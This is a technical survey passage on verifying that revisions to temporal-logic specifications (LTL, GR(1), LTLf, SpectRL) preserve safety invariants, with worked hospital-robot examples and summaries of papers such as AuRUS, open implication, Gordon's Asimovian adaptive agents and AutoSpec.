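People are bad at judging temporal-logic specifications by reading them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether sets of constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. The constraints were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities. On average the participants were right 45% of the time. They tended to call specifications valid, so they judged valid ones more accurately than invalid ones. In a review of a revised safety formula, this bias is worse than the opposite one because it makes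 the reviewer more likely to approve an invalid formula.

A witness trace is easier for a reviewer to judge. Maoz and colleagues built prototypes that compare versions of two kinds of software diagram, one of which describes workflows. In their example, a company's hiring workflow mistakenly let an employee join a project before receiving the key card needed to enter the building. Comparing this workflow with the corrected version returned the faulty sequence as a trace that only the earlier version allowed. The comparison also showed that the corrected version allowed no new traces.

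Two formulas may differ on infinitely many traces, so comparing them leaves open which traces to show as witnesses. For workflows, any witness that only extends a shorter one is dropped. A fixed safety invariant helps with this choice, because a reviewer must see the newly allowed traces that violate it.

NeuroSTAR, a system by Saha and colleagues, translates requirements from ordinary language into LTLf. It runs two language models at two randomness settings each to produce four candidate formulas per requirement. For each candidate, it builds one automaton for the traces that only this candidate allows and another for the traces that this candidate forbids but at least one other allows. It selects at most five short witnesses from each automaton. Language-model judges then vote on whether each trace matches the requirement's intended meaning. The system sends the verdicts back to the models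 that wrote the formulas, which write new ones, and repeats the process until the candidates stabilize.

NeuroSTAR's formulas were equivalent to the reference in 96.4% and 100% of cases on two benchmarks from which the researchers had removed ambiguous sentences. Prompting the same models without the comparison loop produced equivalent formulas in 93.4% and 97.4% of cases, so the loop added about three percentage points. On a version of one benchmark that kept its ambiguous sentences, NeuroSTAR did slightly worse than plain prompting (75.8% against 76.5%).

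The more demanding trial used 108 sections of Virginia's driving code, averaging 273 words each. The four initial candidate formulas were equivalent for only 25% of the sections, compared with 86.7% of the requirements in an existing benchmark of robot instructions. NeuroSTAR selected a formula for 107 sections, but one of these formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human raters looked at a shortest trace that violated the formula and judged whether it also violated the law, which it did in 89 cases. A correct formula must pass this check, but the check is fairly weak because it tests only one trace and can't detect violations of the law that the formula allows.

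Comparison also cannot reveal a mistake that all the candidates contain, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, because no trace separates the candidates on that point. Likewise, a mistake shared by the old and new versions of a revised formula will not show up in the traces that only one of them allows.

Roy and Huang choose between formulas by questioning a user who knows what the task should be. Their program starts with ten labelled traces and lists every formula, up to a size limit, that fits them. It then picks two formulas that disagree and finds a trace that one allows and the other forbids. The user says whether that trace is acceptable, and either answer eliminates at least one formula. In one of their examples, a robot must follow each pickup with a delivery before it picks anything else up. The program's current guess required only a delivery at some later point, so it allowed the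 trace "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejected that trace, which eliminated the guess.

The experiments consisted of 5,540 runs on 36 target formulas. When the program compared its guess with every remaining rival and had no misleading hints, it always found the target or an equivalent formula. On average, it needed 6.2 questions beyond the first ten traces when any sequence of events was allowed, and 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a given environment. Comparing the guess with only three rivals at a time saved a few questions but often failed when traces were restricted to an environment, where many differently written formulas agree on every feasible trace.

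The teacher in these experiments was a program that had the target formula and never mislabelled a trace. The learner was also given the target's size to within one symbol. We do not yet know how well hurried or inattentive people would answer the same questions, and one wrong label would eliminate the correct formula.

### Measuring how much a revision changed

A program that generates hundreds of possible revisions needs a way to rank them, and an obvious choice is to prefer those that change the original formula least. Comparing the formulas' text is a poor way to measure this change, since inserting one "not" can reverse a formula's meaning. Model counting instead measures the change in allowed traces, by counting how many traces of a given length satisfy each formula.

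Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues (2023) use it in *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting*. Their tool, AuRUS, repairs specifications that no controller can satisfy, each of which consists of assumptions about the environment and guarantees about the system. It mutates and recombines formulas, and favours candidates that a controller can satisfy and that stay close to the original S. For a candidate S′ and a length k, part of the score is

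similarity = ½ × [ #(S and S′, k) / #(S, k) + #(S and S′, k) / #(S′, k) ]

where #(S, k) is the number of traces of length k that satisfy S. The first fraction falls when the revision removes traces, and the second falls when it adds them.

An automaton makes the counting easy. For the robot's original formula, write down how many of the four possible moments ({}, {p}, {c} and {d}) lead from each state to each other state, leaving out "dead":

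| From | to waiting | to loaded | to done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| waiting | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| loaded | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| done | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Multiplying this matrix by itself until it reaches the fourth power gives, in its top right corner, the number of four-moment traces that go from "waiting" to "done". There are 33. The same calculation for the two revisions gives:

| Formula | Allowed traces of length 4 | Added | Harmful | Similarity |
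| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 33 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| G not-c replaced with (not-c) U p | 55 | 22 | 22 | 0.80 |
| Task part replaced with F d | 65 | 32 | 0 | 0.75 |

The revision that lets the robot into the corridor scores closer to the original than the harmless revision does. At length 5 the order reverses, with scores of 0.73 and 0.81, so the ranking also depends on the chosen length.

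For infinite traces, AuRUS only estimates the counts, by counting finite paths to accepting states. The estimates can be far from the exact counts. For G (p → X q) at length 4, the estimate is 108, while the exact count is 351. But AuRUS only needs to rank formulas, and the estimates work well for that. In a test on ten sets of 50 formulas, they ranked nine sets exactly as the exact counts did and misplaced two formulas in the tenth. Estimation took about 2 seconds per set, while exact counting took between 1 and 2.5 hours.

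Even with better counting, similarity would not be a reliable safety check. A revision that allowed every trace the original formula allows, plus {p}, {c}, {}, {d}, would have a similarity of 0.985 at length 4. Yet the added trace is the corridor route, the faster of the only two complete runs in the hospital. The count gives every trace equal weight, but a reward for quick delivery would lead the agent to this one.

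Measures over infinite traces can miss a harmful change. Íncer Romeo and colleagues define the distance between two formulas as the share of all traces on which they disagree. This equals the probability that they disagree on a trace where each fact at each moment is set by a fair coin flip. For example, (not-c) U d has measure 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or two thirds. G not-c and "enter the corridor at most once" both have measure zero, because a robot moving by coin flips enters the corridor infinitely often with probability 1. The distance between these two formulas is therefore zero, although the second permits a violation. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (2018) uses the Hausdorff dimension, which can distinguish some sets of measure zero. But it can also give two formulas the same value when one is strictly weaker, as it does for these two corridor rules.

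An example in the AuRUS paper shows how a repair can lose a safety rule. An arbiter decides which of two processes may use a shared resource. It must eventually grant every request and grant nothing while the resource is unavailable. No arbiter can guarantee both, because the resource might never become available. One known repair assumes that the resource becomes available infinitely often. Another, which AuRUS can reach with two mutations, replaces the availability rule with a rule that the two processes never have access at once. An arbiter can satisfy the second repair, but it may now grant access while the resource is unavailable. If the availability rule is a fixed invariant, step 5 rejects this repair however high its similarity score. A single moment with a grant and no available resource is enough for a witness.

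## Comparing two specifications by the controllers they allow

A comparison of traces treats all atomic propositions alike, but the arbiter in the last example controls only its grants, not when a request arrives or whether the resource is available. Such a system cannot pick a trace, so it must follow a rule for responding that works whatever happens next. Two specifications can therefore allow different traces and still allow exactly the same rules, so an entailment check may return a witness trace that no correct system would produce.

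### Assumptions and guarantees

A controller is a rule of this kind. Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a temporal-logic formula. The designer divides the atomic propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which the controller sets. At each moment, the controller chooses its outputs based on the inputs so far. It meets the formula if every possible input sequence produces a trace that satisfies the formula. A formula is realizable if some controller meets it.

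Many useful tasks are unrealizable if the environment can do anything. Designers therefore state assumptions about the environment alongside the guarantees they want from the system, and the controller must meet the guarantees only if the assumptions hold. *Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) presents a specification language built on this division and uses it for a Lego forklift robot. One assumption is that the robot's station sensor does not change its reading while the robot stands still. One guarantee is that the robot stops when someone presses the emergency switch. In experiments, a synthesized controller made the robot lift again when it had already lifted cargo, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. No guarantee had forbidden this, so Maoz and Ringert added one.

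For full LTL, synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a fragment of LTL that avoids this cost by restricting assumptions and guarantees to three forms:

- initial conditions, which concern the first moment;
- safety conditions, which constrain every step from one moment to the next;
- justice conditions, which require something to happen infinitely often.

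A program can decide whether a GR(1) specification is realizable in time cubic in the number of states. Suppose the hospital robot works around the clock, so that its traces are infinite, and let b mean that the service passage is blocked. The robot can deliver only while the passage is clear. Its specification could be:

| Part | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice assumption | G F not-b | a blocked passage always clears again |
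| Safety guarantee | G not-c | the robot never enters the corridor |
| Justice guarantee | G F d | deliveries never stop |

### Open implication

*Open Implication* (Greimel, Bloem and colleagues, 2008) proposes comparing specifications by the controllers that meet them. A formula φ open-implies a formula ψ if every controller that meets φ also meets ψ. Two formulas are open equivalent if each open-implies the other.

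Entailment is enough for open implication, because if every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, so does every trace of a controller that meets φ. The converse fails. Take an arbiter with output g for a grant and input r for a request, and compare "always grant" with "always grant, or the environment requests forever":

G g

G g or G F r

The formulas "always grant" and "always grant, or requests never stop" allow the same controllers, even though a trace with a request at every moment and no grants satisfies only the longer one. If a controller withholds a single grant, "always grant" is false for good, and the longer formula then holds only if requests never stop. The environment can stop requesting at any time, so a controller for the longer formula has to grant at every moment.

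Greimel and colleagues proved that φ open-implies ψ exactly when every trace that satisfies φ and violates ψ contains an output that would be correct only if particular inputs followed. They give an example from a verification project at the chip maker STMicroelectronics, where an arbiter had two requirements. The first was that the numbers of requests and acknowledgments are equal from some time on, and the second was that acknowledgments never outnumber requests. A trace with an acknowledgment, then a request, then nothing more meets the first requirement and breaks the second. But an arbiter that acknowledges early might never receive the matching request, so it can guarantee the first requirement only by waiting for each request before acknowledging it. Every arbiter that implements the first requirement therefore also satisfies the second, which is a safety property not written into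 the first.

For the hospital robot, let r be a call from the ward, and suppose someone revises G not-c to

G not-c or G F r

Entailment fails on a trace in which the robot enters the corridor and the calls continue. Open implication holds because the robot cannot guarantee that the calls will continue after it enters the corridor.

A program can decide open implication in four steps:

1. Build a deterministic automaton for φ.
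2. Find its winning states, from which some controller can still meet φ whatever the inputs.
3. Delete every move for which some input would lead out of the winning states. The remaining automaton accepts exactly the traces that controllers meeting φ can produce.
4. Search those traces for one that violates ψ.

In the arbiter example, the automaton for the longer formula needs two states, "all granted so far" and "missed a grant". The second is not a winning state, because requests may stop. Deleting the moves into it leaves only traces with a grant at every moment, which all satisfy G g.

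The algorithm takes doubly exponential time in the length of φ but only polynomial space in the length of ψ. When ψ is a short invariant, the revised formula φ accounts for almost all of the computation. Entailment is sufficient for open implication and takes less computation to check, so it makes sense to check entailment first and try open implication only if the first check returns a witness.

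An unrealizable formula open-implies every formula, because it has no controllers. A program therefore has to check realizability too, just as an entailment check has to rule out formulas that no trace satisfies.

Greimel and colleagues implemented the check for GR(1) specifications and tested it on an arbiter for a widely used on-chip bus. Engineers had rewritten the bus specification to make synthesis faster, but had not proved that the new version was as strict as the old. The synthesis tool could handle at most 7 devices sharing the bus with the old version, and up to 15 with the new one. Greimel and colleagues used their program to show that the new version open-implies the old. Running this check and then synthesizing from the new version took less time than synthesizing from the old one, in the cases where the tool could handle the old one.

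Applying open implication to a trained agent requires further argument, because a controller must succeed on every sequence of inputs, whereas an agent trained in an MDP is rewarded for succeeding with high probability. If the ward calls at each moment with probability 0.5, the calls continue forever with probability 1, so a policy that drives through the corridor all day satisfies "G not-c or G F r" with probability 1. The entailment check correctly flags this revision in this case. Open implication suits controllers synthesized from the formula, or agents shown to meet the formula on all inputs.

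### How assumptions can undermine an invariant

A specification with assumptions has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold". Strengthening an assumption weakens the specification as a whole, because the assumptions then hold in fewer cases and the controller must meet the guarantees only in those cases.

Suppose someone changes the robot's assumption from "a blocked passage always clears again" to "the passage is never blocked" (G not-b). The guarantees, including G not-c, stay the same, so a reviewer who compares only those will miss the effect of the edit. Once a trolley blocks the passage, the assumption is false, and the specification allows the robot to take the corridor despite G not-c.

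The original assumption was much less dangerous. It fails only if the passage stays blocked forever, which the robot can never detect. If the robot enters the corridor during a blockage and the passage later clears, it violates its specification. By the same reasoning as for the arbiter, a correct controller therefore keeps the robot out.

That argument fails if the controller can make the assumption false. Suppose the robot can block the passage permanently by leaving its own trolley there. Under the plain "if" reading, it then has no guarantees to meet and may use the corridor. GR(1) tools such as Spectra use a stricter reading, in which a safety guarantee must hold at every step for as long as the environment has kept its initial and safety assumptions. Under that reading, a robot that leaves its trolley in the passage no longer has to deliver, but it must still satisfy G not-c. However,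 G not-b is a safety assumption, so once it is broken, the robot no longer has to meet any guarantee under either reading.

Synthesis programs find such escapes because the definition of winning includes them. The standard GR(1) algorithm counts a state as winning if, from there, the system can keep fulfilling its justice guarantees or can permanently prevent a justice assumption from being fulfilled. The system also wins if the environment reaches a state where the safety assumptions allow no next input.

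### A quick comparison of two versions

Full open implication is too slow to run after every edit. Ma’ayan, Maoz and Ringert present a much faster comparison in *Evolution-Aware Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking*. They designed it to speed up realizability checks, which developers run repeatedly while writing a specification. The result for one version often determines the result for the next. The paper does not test the comparison as a safety check.

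Their algorithm compares the assumptions of two versions, and separately the guarantees. On each side it asks whether the initial conditions, the safety conditions and the justice conditions became stronger, weaker, both or neither:

- It joins all the safety conditions of each version into one Boolean formula and looks for a step that one version allows and the other forbids. It treats the initial conditions in the same way.
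- For each old justice condition, it looks for a single new one that implies it. If there is none, it reports a weakening.
- For each new justice condition, it looks for a single old one that implies it. If there is none, it reports a strengthening.

The number of operations is proportional to the number of old justice conditions times the number of new ones. The algorithm does not need to solve the game between system and environment, and the median comparison took 19 milliseconds.

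The algorithm examines one justice condition at a time, so it misses implications that depend on several clauses together. Suppose the robot's guarantees include G F d and G (d → X s), where s means that the robot sends a receipt. Together they imply G F s. If someone adds G F s, the algorithm reports a strengthening, although the specification allows the same traces as before. The algorithm may therefore report a change that makes no difference, but it is still correct whenever it reports that the guarantees did not weaken.

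For some edits, the comparison settles realizability at once:

| Difference between versions | Old version | New version | Share of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | either | same as old | 14.3% |
| Only stronger guarantees or weaker assumptions | unrealizable | unrealizable | 3.1% |
| Only weaker guarantees or stronger assumptions | realizable | realizable | 6.9% |

The shares come from 3,100 pairs of consecutive versions, which logging software recorded while 11 teams of third-year computer science students specified four robot systems. In a further 45% of pairs, the program could reuse the old version's winning states to shorten the computation. Some shortcut applied in 69% of pairs in all. Average checking time fell from 34.6 to 23.4 seconds, while the median fell only from 4.03 to 3.55 seconds. The gains were largest for slow checks, with the program running about eight times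 faster on average where a shortcut applied and the ordinary check took over a minute.

Any edit in the last row of the table is certain to leave the specification realizable, which is useful to a developer. These are also the edits that can remove an invariant, by weakening a guarantee or strengthening an assumption. A safety reviewer should therefore examine them closely, because a tool that reports only realizability would approve them.

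The pattern in the middle row is reassuring, and it is just as useful when the old version was realizable. If no guarantee became weaker and no assumption became stronger, every controller that meets the new version also meets the old one, so any invariant that the old version enforced still holds. For all other edits, the reviewer can use the comparison to find which part to examine. Ma'ayan and colleagues mention help with specification review only as future work, so nobody knows how many dangerous edits the comparison would catch in practice or how many false alarms it would raise.

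### Adding a goal to a running agent

A revision can also arrive after the controller has started. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that receives a new goal while carrying out an old one. The agent needs a new strategy that satisfies the old goal, evaluated from the beginning of the run, and the new goal, evaluated from the present moment.

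Suppose the hospital robot's goal is F (p and F d), and it has already picked up the medicine and driven two steps, so its history is {p}, {}, {}. It now receives the extra goal F p, to fetch a second load. The synthesis program builds a DFA for each goal and runs the old goal's DFA through the history, which puts it in the state "loaded". It then forms the product with the new goal's DFA and solves the game. The robot may deliver first and then fetch the second load. If the program had restarted the old formula from the present, the first pickup would not have counted, and the robot would have had to make another delivery after the second pickup.

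History matters even more for invariants. Suppose the robot may enter the corridor at most once per shift and has already done so before the revision. If the check restarts the invariant's automaton at the revision, it will allow a second entry. The automaton therefore has to track the whole run, including the part before the revision.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the old strategy followed by the new one still achieves the old goal. In the worst case the problem is no harder than ordinary LTLf synthesis. The program detects when goals conflict, but they leave the choice of which goal to drop to future work. An invariant that is treated as just another goal could therefore be dropped.

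Listing an invariant as a goal also fails to enforce it for the whole run. In LTLf synthesis, a strategy achieves a goal if some finite prefix of each run satisfies it. If the robot starts outside the corridor, G not-c is true of the run's first moment, so the robot has achieved the goal immediately and may enter the corridor later. The product in the algorithm is stricter because it requires both goals to hold on the same finite prefix, but the invariant no longer applies after that prefix ends. A "never" rule must therefore restrict every move the agent makes, for as long as it runs.

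### Weakening a specification after a surprise

The opposite kind of revision removes requirements. When the environment violates a specification's assumptions at run time, the system no longer has to meet its guarantees. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) use the trace that violated an assumption to look for weaker assumptions that allow it and, if necessary, weaker guarantees that make the specification realizable again.

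One example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and must be off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The two rules are compatible only under the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, and in the example this assumption eventually fails.

A simple baseline method deletes the broken assumption, then deletes the fewest guarantees needed to make the rest realizable. For the pump, it finds two solutions. One drops the water rule, and the other drops the methane rule, which allows a controller that runs the pump continuously. Neither is better by the method's logical criteria. Georgescu and colleagues point out that only someone who knows what the propositions mean can see that the methane rule matters more, and they leave ranking guarantees by importance to future work.

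Their main method weakens formulas instead of deleting them. It can add a condition to a rule, add an alternative way of satisfying it, or change "now" to "eventually". After weakening the assumptions, it checks realizability. If the specification is still unrealizable, it takes a play in which the environment defeats the system, weakens the guarantees until they permit that play, and tries again. Changing "now" to "eventually" is especially risky for an invariant. It turns G not-c into G F not-c, which lets the robot enter the corridor any number of times, provided that it always eventually leaves.

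When two adaptations have equivalent guarantees, the method selects the one with stronger assumptions, because weakening an assumption too far after one unexpected event may require weakening the guarantees more after the next. But a stronger assumption also leaves more situations in which the controller does not have to meet its guarantees.

In all five case studies, the method found an adaptation that ranked above every baseline solution. For the pump, it examined 3,762 realizable specifications and 809 unrealizable ones before merging the best into one. Because it examines so many specifications, the method is better suited to preparing in advance for likely surprises than to reacting while the system runs.

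Georgescu and colleagues report that the adapted specifications keep all the original guarantees. Their listing for the pump, however, contains a weaker methane rule than the original. In the listed version:

- high water requires the pump to be on at the next moment;
- methane requires the pump to be off at the next moment, unless methane and high water are both present then, and in any case off at some later moment;
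- the environment never produces methane and high water together while the pump is on. This is the new assumption.

Suppose methane and high water occur together while the pump is off, and both are gone a moment later. The water rule then requires the pump to be on and the methane rule requires it to be off, so the controller fails. It can avoid this only by switching the pump on while methane and high water are both present. That violates the new assumption, after which the specification places no further requirements on the controller. The adapted specification is therefore realizable, but every controller that meets it runs the pump while methane is present.

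### Keeping the invariant out of reach

These methods do not protect invariants by default, so the person or program making the revision has to. The obvious step is to mark the invariant as a formula that may not be deleted or weakened. If the methane rule is marked, the baseline can no longer drop it. Georgescu and colleagues give a better repair that leaves the rule intact and requires the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane.

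Marking the formula is not enough if the invariant remains conditional on assumptions. The repaired specification still assumes that running the pump for two moments brings the water down. If the water stays high, the assumption fails and the controller is free to run the pump in methane. The invariant I therefore has to stand outside the condition:

(assumptions → task guarantees) and I

A controller that meets this formula keeps I true whatever the environment does, even if it violates the assumptions. A program can enforce I with a shield, which is computed as for an MDP except that the environment's inputs replace random outcomes.

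Some invariants cannot be kept against every input. Safety then depends on assumptions about the environment, which need the same protection as the invariant itself. Revisions of the task must not strengthen these assumptions, and the controller must not be able to make them fail. If the system detects that an assumption is false, rewriting the task cannot restore the guarantee, and someone has to decide what the system should do instead.

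## Edits that keep an invariant without a new check

If an edit to a formula only removes traces, any invariant that held for the old formula also holds for the new one. A similar rule applies to agents that edit their own plans while they work. For some types of edit, knowing the type is enough to show that an invariant such as "never delete a user's file" still holds, however large the plan is. Diana Gordon proved which types these are in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) and devised quick tests for the rest. She had introduced the idea of property-preserving edits in *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998).

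### Plans that agents edit themselves

In Gordon's setting, each agent's plan is a finite automaton whose states stand for subtasks. Each edge has a condition, the set of joint actions that take the agent along it. A joint action consists of one action by every agent at the same step, so an agent's next state can depend on what the others do. The plan allows every infinite sequence of joint actions that follows the edges from an initial state, and a property holds of the plan if all these sequences satisfy it.

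A model checker verifies the plan before the agent starts work. An evolutionary algorithm then adapts the plan by making one small random change at a time. Gordon considers two kinds of property that should still hold after these changes. An invariance property holds if some joint action never happens, as in the hospital robot's G not-c. A response property holds if every trigger is eventually followed by a response. For example, the robot's G (p → F d) means that every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery.

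Her main example has three agents on another planet. Rover F collects samples far away and delivers them to rover I. Rover I delivers them to the lander L, which transmits data to Earth. There are two properties:

- I never delivers while L is transmitting, because the lander should not receive new data while sending old data.
- If F delivers, then L eventually receives.

The first property depends on how the plans interact. When the lander transmits while I is receiving samples from F, the lander moves to a state in which it can only receive. I moves to its delivering state at the same step, so the lander is ready for the delivery. Gordon's model checker confirmed both properties. The product of the three plans has only 12 states, but she doubts that most readers could verify the properties from the diagrams.

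### Which edits keep which properties

Gordon builds all her edits from four basic ones:

- **Delete** removes an edge.
- **Specialise** removes some joint actions from an edge's condition but keeps the edge.
- **Add** creates an edge.
- **Generalise** puts new joint actions on an existing edge.

A **move** takes joint actions off one edge and puts them on another edge that leaves the same state. The first step is a delete or specialise. The second is a generalise if the other edge already exists, and an add if it doesn't. **Stay** is a move onto a state's self-loop, so the agent remains in that state.

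Deleting and specialising preserve every temporal property because the edited plan, like a strengthened formula, allows only what the original allowed. If the lander's transmitter breaks and the lander deletes "transmit" from its plan, both properties still hold, and nobody has to run the model checker again.

Deleting an edge between a trigger and its response does not break a response property. Suppose the hospital robot can wait or pick up medicine at the depot, and after a pickup its only action is to deliver. If an edit deletes the delivery edge, no infinite sequence includes a pickup, so G (p → F d) still holds. But a real robot could pick up the medicine and get stuck. Gordon rules out such dead ends by assuming that the learning program always leaves the agent a next move. The program also has to check that the plan still allows at least one sequence, but that check alone would not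 detect this dead end, because the robot can still wait at the depot forever.

For invariants, Gordon proves that an edit type is safe exactly when it cannot make any new state or joint action reachable. Under that condition, every joint action in the edited plan's sequences already occurred in some sequence of the original plan, where none was forbidden. Otherwise, the edit may make a forbidden action reachable.

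Moves onto an existing edge meet this condition because the agent could already take the moved actions in the state where the edge starts and could already reach the state where it ends. Stay also meets it, because it leads back to a state the agent has already reached. A move onto a new edge is riskier because it might connect the working plan to a disused state from an earlier version, and the robot may enter the corridor in that state.

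Response properties are easier to break, because an edit can create a loop that the agent repeats forever without giving the response. For example, applying stay to the pickup in the original depot plan keeps the robot in its depot state after it picks up medicine, so it can pick up medicine forever and never deliver any. The edited plan still satisfies G not-c but no longer satisfies G (p → F d).

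| Edit | Invariants | Responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete or specialise | kept | kept |
| Move onto an existing edge | kept | may break |
| Stay | kept | may break |
| Move onto a new edge | may break | may break |
| Generalise or add | may break | may break |

The middle column applies only to invariants in the narrow sense, which concern single moments. It does not cover a rule such as "after picking up medicine, the robot must not be in the lift at the next step". Suppose the robot can enter the lift from the depot, but a pickup takes it to a "loaded" state in which it can only drive. Applying stay to the pickup keeps the robot at the depot, where it can enter the lift at the next step. To cover such a rule, a program can combine the plan with the rule's automaton. In that product, the edit makes a new state reachable, "at the depot, having just picked up", so the edit needs a check.

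### When each agent edits its own plan

The table applies to a single agent or to agents that all follow one joint plan. If each agent keeps and edits its own plan, only the delete and specialise edits remain safe without a check.

The lander shows why. Suppose it applies stay to its own plan, so that after transmitting it remains in its transmitting state instead of moving on to receive. This adds no reachable states to its plan. But suppose F delivers, I receives and L transmits at the same step. I moves to its delivering state as before, while L stays in its transmitting state. At the next step I delivers and L may transmit, which breaks the invariant. The response property also fails, because I has to stay in its delivering state as long as L transmits, so L can go on transmitting forever without receiving.

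Generalising can also become riskier when separate plans are combined, because it can add an edge to the joint plan. The joint plan has an edge only where the conditions of the separate plans overlap, and new actions on one agent's existing edge can create an overlap where there was none.

### Testing only what an edit added

Even when an edit might break a property, a program can avoid repeating the whole check. Because the property held before the edit, the program can check only what changed.

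An edit that generalises an edge of a single or joint plan cannot break an invariant if the original check never reached the state that the edge leaves. If the check did reach that state, the program looks up whether any of the new joint actions is forbidden. This test is sound (it never approves a violation) and complete (it never rejects a harmless edit). The edge already existed, so the edit makes no new states reachable, and only the new joint actions can violate the invariant. The test's running time depends on the number of new joint actions and the number of forbidden ones, not on the size of the plan.

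An added edge may make a new part of the plan reachable. Gordon's algorithm for this case restarts the search at the changed state, follows only the changed action at first, and then explores any states that the original search did not visit. It is also exact for invariants, but in the worst case it takes as long as a full check.

Her quick test for responses works only when an edit puts more actions on an existing edge of a single or joint plan. It compares the new joint actions with those already on the edge:

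- If every old action is a response, every new one must be a response too, and none may be a trigger.
- If some old action is not a response, it is enough that none of the new ones is a trigger.

The second rule works because sequences that used the non-response action already satisfied the property, so any response they needed comes before or after that edge. That response still comes if the agent takes one of the new actions.

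The test is sound but not complete. For example, if an edge allows only "deliver" and an edit adds "wait", the test rejects the edit even if the robot always delivers at the next step.

### How much time the tests saved

Gordon timed the algorithms on random plans for three agents with 12 possible joint actions. Each agent's plan had 25 or 45 states, so the largest joint plans had 45³ = 91,125 states. At each size, every algorithm ran 30 times, six times for each of five properties. These are the average times for the 45-state plans:

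| Edit and property | Full check | Faster method | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any single change, invariant | 0.40 s | 0.0018 s | about 230 |
| Any single change, response | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | about 8 |
| Generalise, invariant | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 |
| Generalise, response | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million |

In the first two rows, each agent had its own plan, and the times include rebuilding the joint plan. Gordon's headline speed-up of half a billion times comes from the last row.

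That figure compares two programs that do very different amounts of work. The quick test makes a few comparisons and returns either "succeeds" or "avoid this edit". The full check lists every violation, an average of 12,553 per run, and starts a separate search for a loop at each reachable state where a trigger has not yet been followed by its response. In the experiments with other single changes, which produced no violations, the full search took 0.18 seconds once the joint plan was ready. The quick test would be about 30,000 times faster than that. Gordon's more thorough incremental method for responses, which repeats the search from the changed states, took 2,424 seconds on the generalised plans, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the full check.

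The quick test also rejected 22 of the 30 edits at each plan size, although 10 of those 22 were safe for the 25-state plans and 15 were safe for the 45-state plans. Gordon argues that the test's speed makes up for this, because an agent can try many edits until one passes. This argument is reasonable if the agent has many acceptable edits to choose from, but less so if it needs a particular one to cope with a fault.

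The starting plans were also unusually simple. Gordon made sure they satisfied the response properties by removing every trigger, so the properties held only because no response was ever required. The experiments therefore give little indication of how often the quick test would reject safe edits to plans that already contain triggers and responses.

Gordon considered blocking forbidden actions at run time instead, but objected that nobody would then know whether the plan still worked well without those actions. In a later interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gordon, by then named Diana Spears, said that formal methods are hard to scale up to complex real-world problems and that she had come to lean towards run-time checking.

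### Refining a task that the agent cannot learn

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that edits the task instead of the plan. AutoSpec takes a task that an agent has failed to learn and makes it more specific. Every run that satisfies the new version is meant to satisfy the original too.

The tasks are written in SpectRL, a language for instructions such as "reach this region", "stay inside that one", "do this, then that" and "do this or that". Each task corresponds to a graph without loops, where each vertex is a region and each edge is an instruction to travel from one region to the next without leaving a given safe area. A run succeeds if it follows a path through the graph from the start to the goal.

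A standard learning algorithm first trains a separate policy for each edge. If one of these policies succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec samples some of its runs and tries four edits, stopping at the first that raises the success rate above a chosen threshold:

1. SeqRefine shrinks the target region to the part that the sampled runs reached, and cuts the area around observed failures out of the safe area.
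2. AddRefine inserts a waypoint, based on the midpoints of successful runs.
3. PastRefine shrinks the starting region to the part from which runs succeeded.
4. OrRefine adds a detour through another region that already has an edge to the target.

The first three edits only narrow the task. A run that reaches the smaller target has also reached the larger one, and a run that reaches the target through the waypoint without leaving the safe area has also completed the original edge. OrRefine adds an edge, and in Gordon's plans an added edge would need a new check. Here, the whole detour has to stay inside the original edge's safe area, so a run that reaches the target by the detour has also completed the original edge.

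Ambadkar and colleagues state their theorem for all four edits, but their proof for OrRefine covers only runs that continue from the detour to the original target. If the detour region has a second exit, the theorem can fail. Suppose the hospital robot must collect a load from the depot or the pharmacy and take it to the ward or the clinic. It must stay out of the corridor on its way to the pharmacy or the clinic, but may use it on other legs. If the leg from the depot to the ward is hard to learn, OrRefine adds a leg from the depot to the pharmacy, which permits the corridor because the leg to the ward did. The robot can now go from the depot through the corridor to the pharmacy, and then to the clinic. The original task forbids this run, whether the robot collects its load at the depot or the pharmacy. In the paper's largest test task, each region that could serve as a detour has only one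 exit, so this problem does not arise.

The researchers tested each edit on a simulated nine-room building with a fault that the edit was meant to fix:

| Edit | Fault in the original task | Success before | Success after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeqRefine, target region | part of the goal is a blocked room | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine, safe area | the shortest path uses a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
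| AddRefine | the route is too long for one policy | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | some starting points cannot lead to the goal | 40% | 80% |

In the OrRefine experiment, the direct path was completely blocked, and the edit gave the agent another way to the goal. AutoSpec also improved learning for a simulated robot arm that had to reach around a wall it could not detect.

In a building with 100 rooms, the success rate rose from nearly 0% to about 60% when AutoSpec was added to DiRL, a learning algorithm that explores the graph systematically. With walls and regions in random positions, DiRL succeeded about 20% of the time alone and 50% to 60% with AutoSpec. The refinements increased the average running time from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec could not help another algorithm, LSTS, which spread its attempts over all the edges and never completed some of them, leaving no successful runs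 from which to compute a refinement.

If the original task entails an invariant, for example because every edge's safe area excludes the corridor, and the edits only narrow the task, then every successful run of the refined version also satisfies the invariant. The theorem does not cover failed runs, which make up 40% of the total at a success rate of 60%, and some of these may have failed because the robot entered the corridor.

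### What the plan has to list

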